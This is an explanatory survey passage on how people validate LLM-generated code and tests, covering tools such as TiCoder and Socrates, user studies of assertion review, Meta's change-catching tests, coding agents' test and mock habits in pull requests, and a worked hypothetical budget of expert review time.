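Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, presented TiCoder, a tool that has users judge generated tests before seeing any code. A model writes several candidate programs and tests. TiCoder runs every program on every test, then has the user judge the test that splits the programs most evenly between passing and failing. It scores each test by the ratio of the smaller group to the larger.

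Of the four shipping programs in the earlier table, two pass the test "50 gives 0" and two fail it, so the test scores 1. Three pass "80 gives 0" and one fails it, so that test scores 1/3. All four pass "30 gives 5", which scores 0. TiCoder would therefore show the user "50 gives 0", and either answer would eliminate two programs.

In the user study, 15 programmers each worked on three small Python tasks, using a different assistant for each task. Every task had five candidate programs, and participants had to find the correct one.

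| What the assistant did first | Average correctness | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it showed all five programs | 0.40 | 328 seconds |
| Asked whether two tests were right | 0.84 | 284 seconds |
| Asked for the expected outputs of two tests | 0.64 | 254 seconds |

Only the difference in correctness between the first two rows is statistically significant. The answers also removed one or two programs from the list, so some of the gain may come from having fewer programs to compare.

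One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. Everyone who saw a test that expected 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 correctly approved it. When the assistant asked for the output instead, half of the participants answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have approved a test that expected 3. They recommend letting users skip a question, because a wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

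They also simulated a user who always answers correctly. On the MBPP tasks, one answer raised the share of GPT-4-32k's programs that were correct from 67% to 82%, and five answers raised it to 84%. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits.

Newer tools use questions that each cover a whole class of inputs. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, built Socrates, which uses multiple-choice questions of this kind. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or all the original rows? People answered these questions 38% more accurately than questions from earlier methods, which mostly had them give the right output for a particular input, and took a similar amount of time or less. Socrates found the intended program for every task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36%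 of them. The tasks involved transforming tables and data files and editing or searching for images, so the results may not apply to ordinary software.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has users review a plain-language description of the code instead of tests. Its tool produces the description mostly by fixed rules, since a model's summary might leave out details, and highlights the lines that seem to conflict with the user's request. Across two benchmarks, the tool raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94% and did better than TiCoder.

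### Which judgments a test can store

Once a reviewer has confirmed that 50 should give 0, the test records that decision, and nobody has to make it again until the rule changes. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the elements that two lists share. The user rejects one generated test, which establishes that the result should contain no duplicates, and the approved tests remain as regression tests. A test can also record that an invalid input should raise an error, or that a fixed bug should not reappear.

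A generated test can't record a decision that nobody has made. Yuan and colleagues studied about 200 bugs each from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on a hard Python benchmark. More than four in five were visible in a plain-language description of the program. Of these, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something open and the model made a plausible choice, such as filtering out records that the user wanted to keep. If the same model writes the tests, they may well reflect the same choice, and a reviewer will notice only if a test happens to show a record being removed.

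Security is also hard to capture in tests, because it usually concerns every input an attacker might try. If the shop's program builds a database query from a customer's text, a test can show that one known attack fails, but not that all attacks do. Design is even harder to test, because a tangled function can pass the same tests as a clear one. Someone has to read the code to decide whether the next developer will be able to change it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviews also spread knowledge of the code through a team. A reviewer who reads only inputs and outputs learns little about how the program works.

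### How often people approve wrong assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten small functions, each with a description and a model-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was right. The assertions, half of which were wrong, were postconditions. A postcondition states something that should hold for every output, so these were harder to read than a single input with its expected result.

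The participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. A wrong assertion for it required the result [1, 1] for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], although the function correctly returns [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function.

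Participants who spotted a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Explanations written by a model didn't help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no explanation, and they felt more confident.

A reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a generated assertion is correct if the reviewer approves 74% of correct assertions and 51% of wrong ones. If 80% of generated assertions are correct, then by Bayes' theorem 85% of the approved ones are correct.

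People probably judge a single input and output more accurately than this. In one TiCoder task, both tests had wrong expected results, and all the participants who had to judge them, only about five people, rejected them. Kaufman and colleagues also had ten programmers think aloud. When they considered an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through a concrete input and output that broke it, which suggests that examples help people find mistakes.

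People also leave wrong expectations in tests they write with a model's help. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 30 participants produced 1,780 tests this way. Of these, 158 failed even on a version of the program without planted faults, and a researcher had to inspect them. Some contradicted the program's documentation. Once merged, such tests tend to stay in a project.

### Tests meant to fail on a proposed change

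Most test generators keep only tests that pass on the current code. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, instead looked for tests that pass on the old version of a program and fail on a proposed new one. The expected answers come from the old version, so a fault introduced by the change can't influence them.

Suppose a developer adds express shipping and accidentally changes `>=` to `>`. The test that an order of 50 has a shipping charge of 0 passes on the old version and fails on the new one. It would also fail if the shop had deliberately raised the threshold to 60. The failure shows only that the behavior has changed, so someone has to determine whether the change was intended.

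#### Generating and filtering candidates

Meta used two methods to generate these tests for changes that another system had flagged as risky. The simpler one treats the new version as a mutant of the old one and has a model write tests that tell them apart. The other works in four steps:

1. A model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and lists mistakes that a developer might make while carrying it out.
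2. It writes each mistake into the old version as a mutant.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on a mutant.
4. The system runs these tests on the real new version and keeps those that fail.

The table compares the two methods with three others that ignore the change. A candidate is a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one.

| Method | Tests | Candidates | Changes with a candidate |
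|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation-guided tests for the new version that happened to fail on it | 13,001 | 0.2% | – |
| Mutation-guided tests for the old version | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| TestGen-LLM on the old version, no coverage condition | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| New version treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Purpose and likely mistakes inferred | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Most candidates were false alarms. Engineers read 600 of them and wrote rules to recognize common causes of false alarms, such as a test that depends on how often one function calls another. Other rules flag suspicious cases, for instance a value that switches from true to false after a change meant only to reorganize the code. Several language models also rated how likely each failure was to reveal an unexpected bug.

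Discarding the candidates the models rated lowest cut the engineers' review work by about 70%. Over 98% of the discarded candidates were false alarms, but Becker and colleagues warn that this figure means little, since a filter that rejected everything would also score highly. They believe they discarded no real faults.

#### What reached the engineers

Over about six weeks in 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about the remaining candidates. Eight were real faults (one passage in the paper counts seven), and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. With so few cases, the true share of candidates that are real faults could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The study doesn't show how many faulty changes produced no candidate. The method also can't check new features.

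Failures from correct and incorrect tests look the same at first, so someone has to work out the correct behavior before deciding whether to repair the code or discard the test. At Meta, there were about four false alarms for each real fault. If dismissing a false alarm takes three minutes, reviewers spend 12 minutes on false alarms for each fault they find, which is worthwhile if the fault is serious. If it takes half an hour, they spend two hours.

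The team therefore first described the change in behavior to engineers, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether they expected it. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes, and they had to look at the test code only if the change surprised them. Some questions take much longer, such as whether it matters that items in a large data structure now appear in a different order.

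### Tests in agents' pull requests

Coding agents now submit many of their tests to reviewers in pull requests. The share of agents' pull requests that touched a test file rose from 31% to 52% during 2025, according to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026).

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that agents had worked on with 95,759 that showed no sign of an agent, all from the same 391 Java projects. About 60% of each group changed test code. But projects differ in how much they test and how much they use agents. Within a single project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed tests were 1.65 times as high if an agent had taken part.

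The agents' pull requests added tests more often but modified and deleted them less often. A growing suite takes more work to maintain, and its older tests can go out of date. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed without checking the updated behavior. An agent that responds only to failures would overlook these tests.

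The evidence on the quality of the new tests is mixed. In the Java projects, agents' new tests contained an oracle more often, and their pull requests covered their own production code about as well as other pull requests did. But *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that 11.58% of the assertions in agents' test files were ambiguous or impossible to classify, versus 1.46% in human-written files. The study didn't run the tests, so some of the difference may reflect assertion styles that its classifier didn't recognize.

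#### Replacing real components with mocks

A mock is a stand-in for a component that the code depends on, such as a database or a web service. Suppose the shipping function looks up an order's total in a database. A test can replace the database with a mock that always returns the number 50, which makes the test fast and repeatable. But if the real database returns the text "50.00", the function may crash in use while the test still passes. A model writing a mock can make a wrong assumption about the database, just as it can get an expected answer wrong.

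Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied 1.25 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Part of this gap comes from differences between projects. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the typical shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others. In 282 projects with less agent activity, they were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference.

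These figures measure how often agents add mocks, whether or not the mocks are needed. The researchers identified mocks by words such as "mock" and "fake" in the names in the code, and didn't judge whether the real component would have worked as well. A reviewer has to make that judgment for each test. Incorrect mocks were also a common source of false alarms at Meta.

#### What reviewers did

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. However, 40% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 22% of human pull requests lacked an independent reviewer. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer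 or as the author. A developer who wrote an ambiguous request may overlook the same ambiguity in the agent's tests.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests that changed program code, projects merged 62% of those with test changes and 77% of those without. Pull requests with tests tend to be larger, and larger ones are harder to get merged, so the gap doesn't show that reviewers objected to the tests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which pull requests were rejected mainly because reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed. These studies count reviews and merges, which don't show whether anyone checked a test's expected answer.

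### A hypothetical budget of expert minutes

An expert who can't check every test has to choose which ones to look at. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing reviews that ask the expert to approve every test with reviews that ask about only selected tests. The following numbers are invented to illustrate such a comparison.

A model writes a program and 100 tests with one assertion each.

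| Expected answer | Program's output | Result | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | passes | 74 |
| Right | Wrong | fails | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | fails | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | passes | 6 |

The last row contains the shared errors. Checking one assertion takes two minutes, close to the average time per question in the experiment with 86 programmers. For now, we assume the expert is always right.

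| What the expert checks | Minutes | Wrong tests found among failures (of 12) | Fault-revealing tests confirmed (of 8) | Shared errors found (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every assertion | 200 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Only the 20 failing tests | 40 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 tests at random | 40 | 2.4 on average | 1.6 on average | 1.2 on average |

A reviewer who checks only the failing tests, where the test and the code disagree, resolves every disagreement in a fifth of the time but can't find an error that the test and the code share. This strategy also requires a test-generation tool that keeps its failing tests unchanged.

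A random sample of the same size leaves most of the disagreements unresolved and has a 25% chance of missing all six shared errors. Its advantage is that it includes passing tests, so reviewers can use it to roughly estimate how many of those are wrong.

The expert could also combine the two, checking the 20 failures and then ten random passing tests. This takes 60 minutes and has a 56% chance of finding at least one shared error. One may be enough to expose the others if they all come from the same misreading of the request.

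At the accuracy rates from the same experiment, a fallible expert who checked all 100 assertions would accept about nine of the 18 wrong ones, including about three of the six shared errors, and reject about 21 of the 82 correct ones. Fewer than a third of the rejected assertions would be wrong. Experts would probably make fewer mistakes on simple inputs and outputs, but 200 minutes of checking still wouldn't guarantee a correct set of tests.

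An expert who checked every assertion perfectly would still miss any fault that none of the 100 inputs reaches. To find such faults, as well as security holes and unwritten requirements, the expert would have to spend some of the time on the code and the request instead of the tests.
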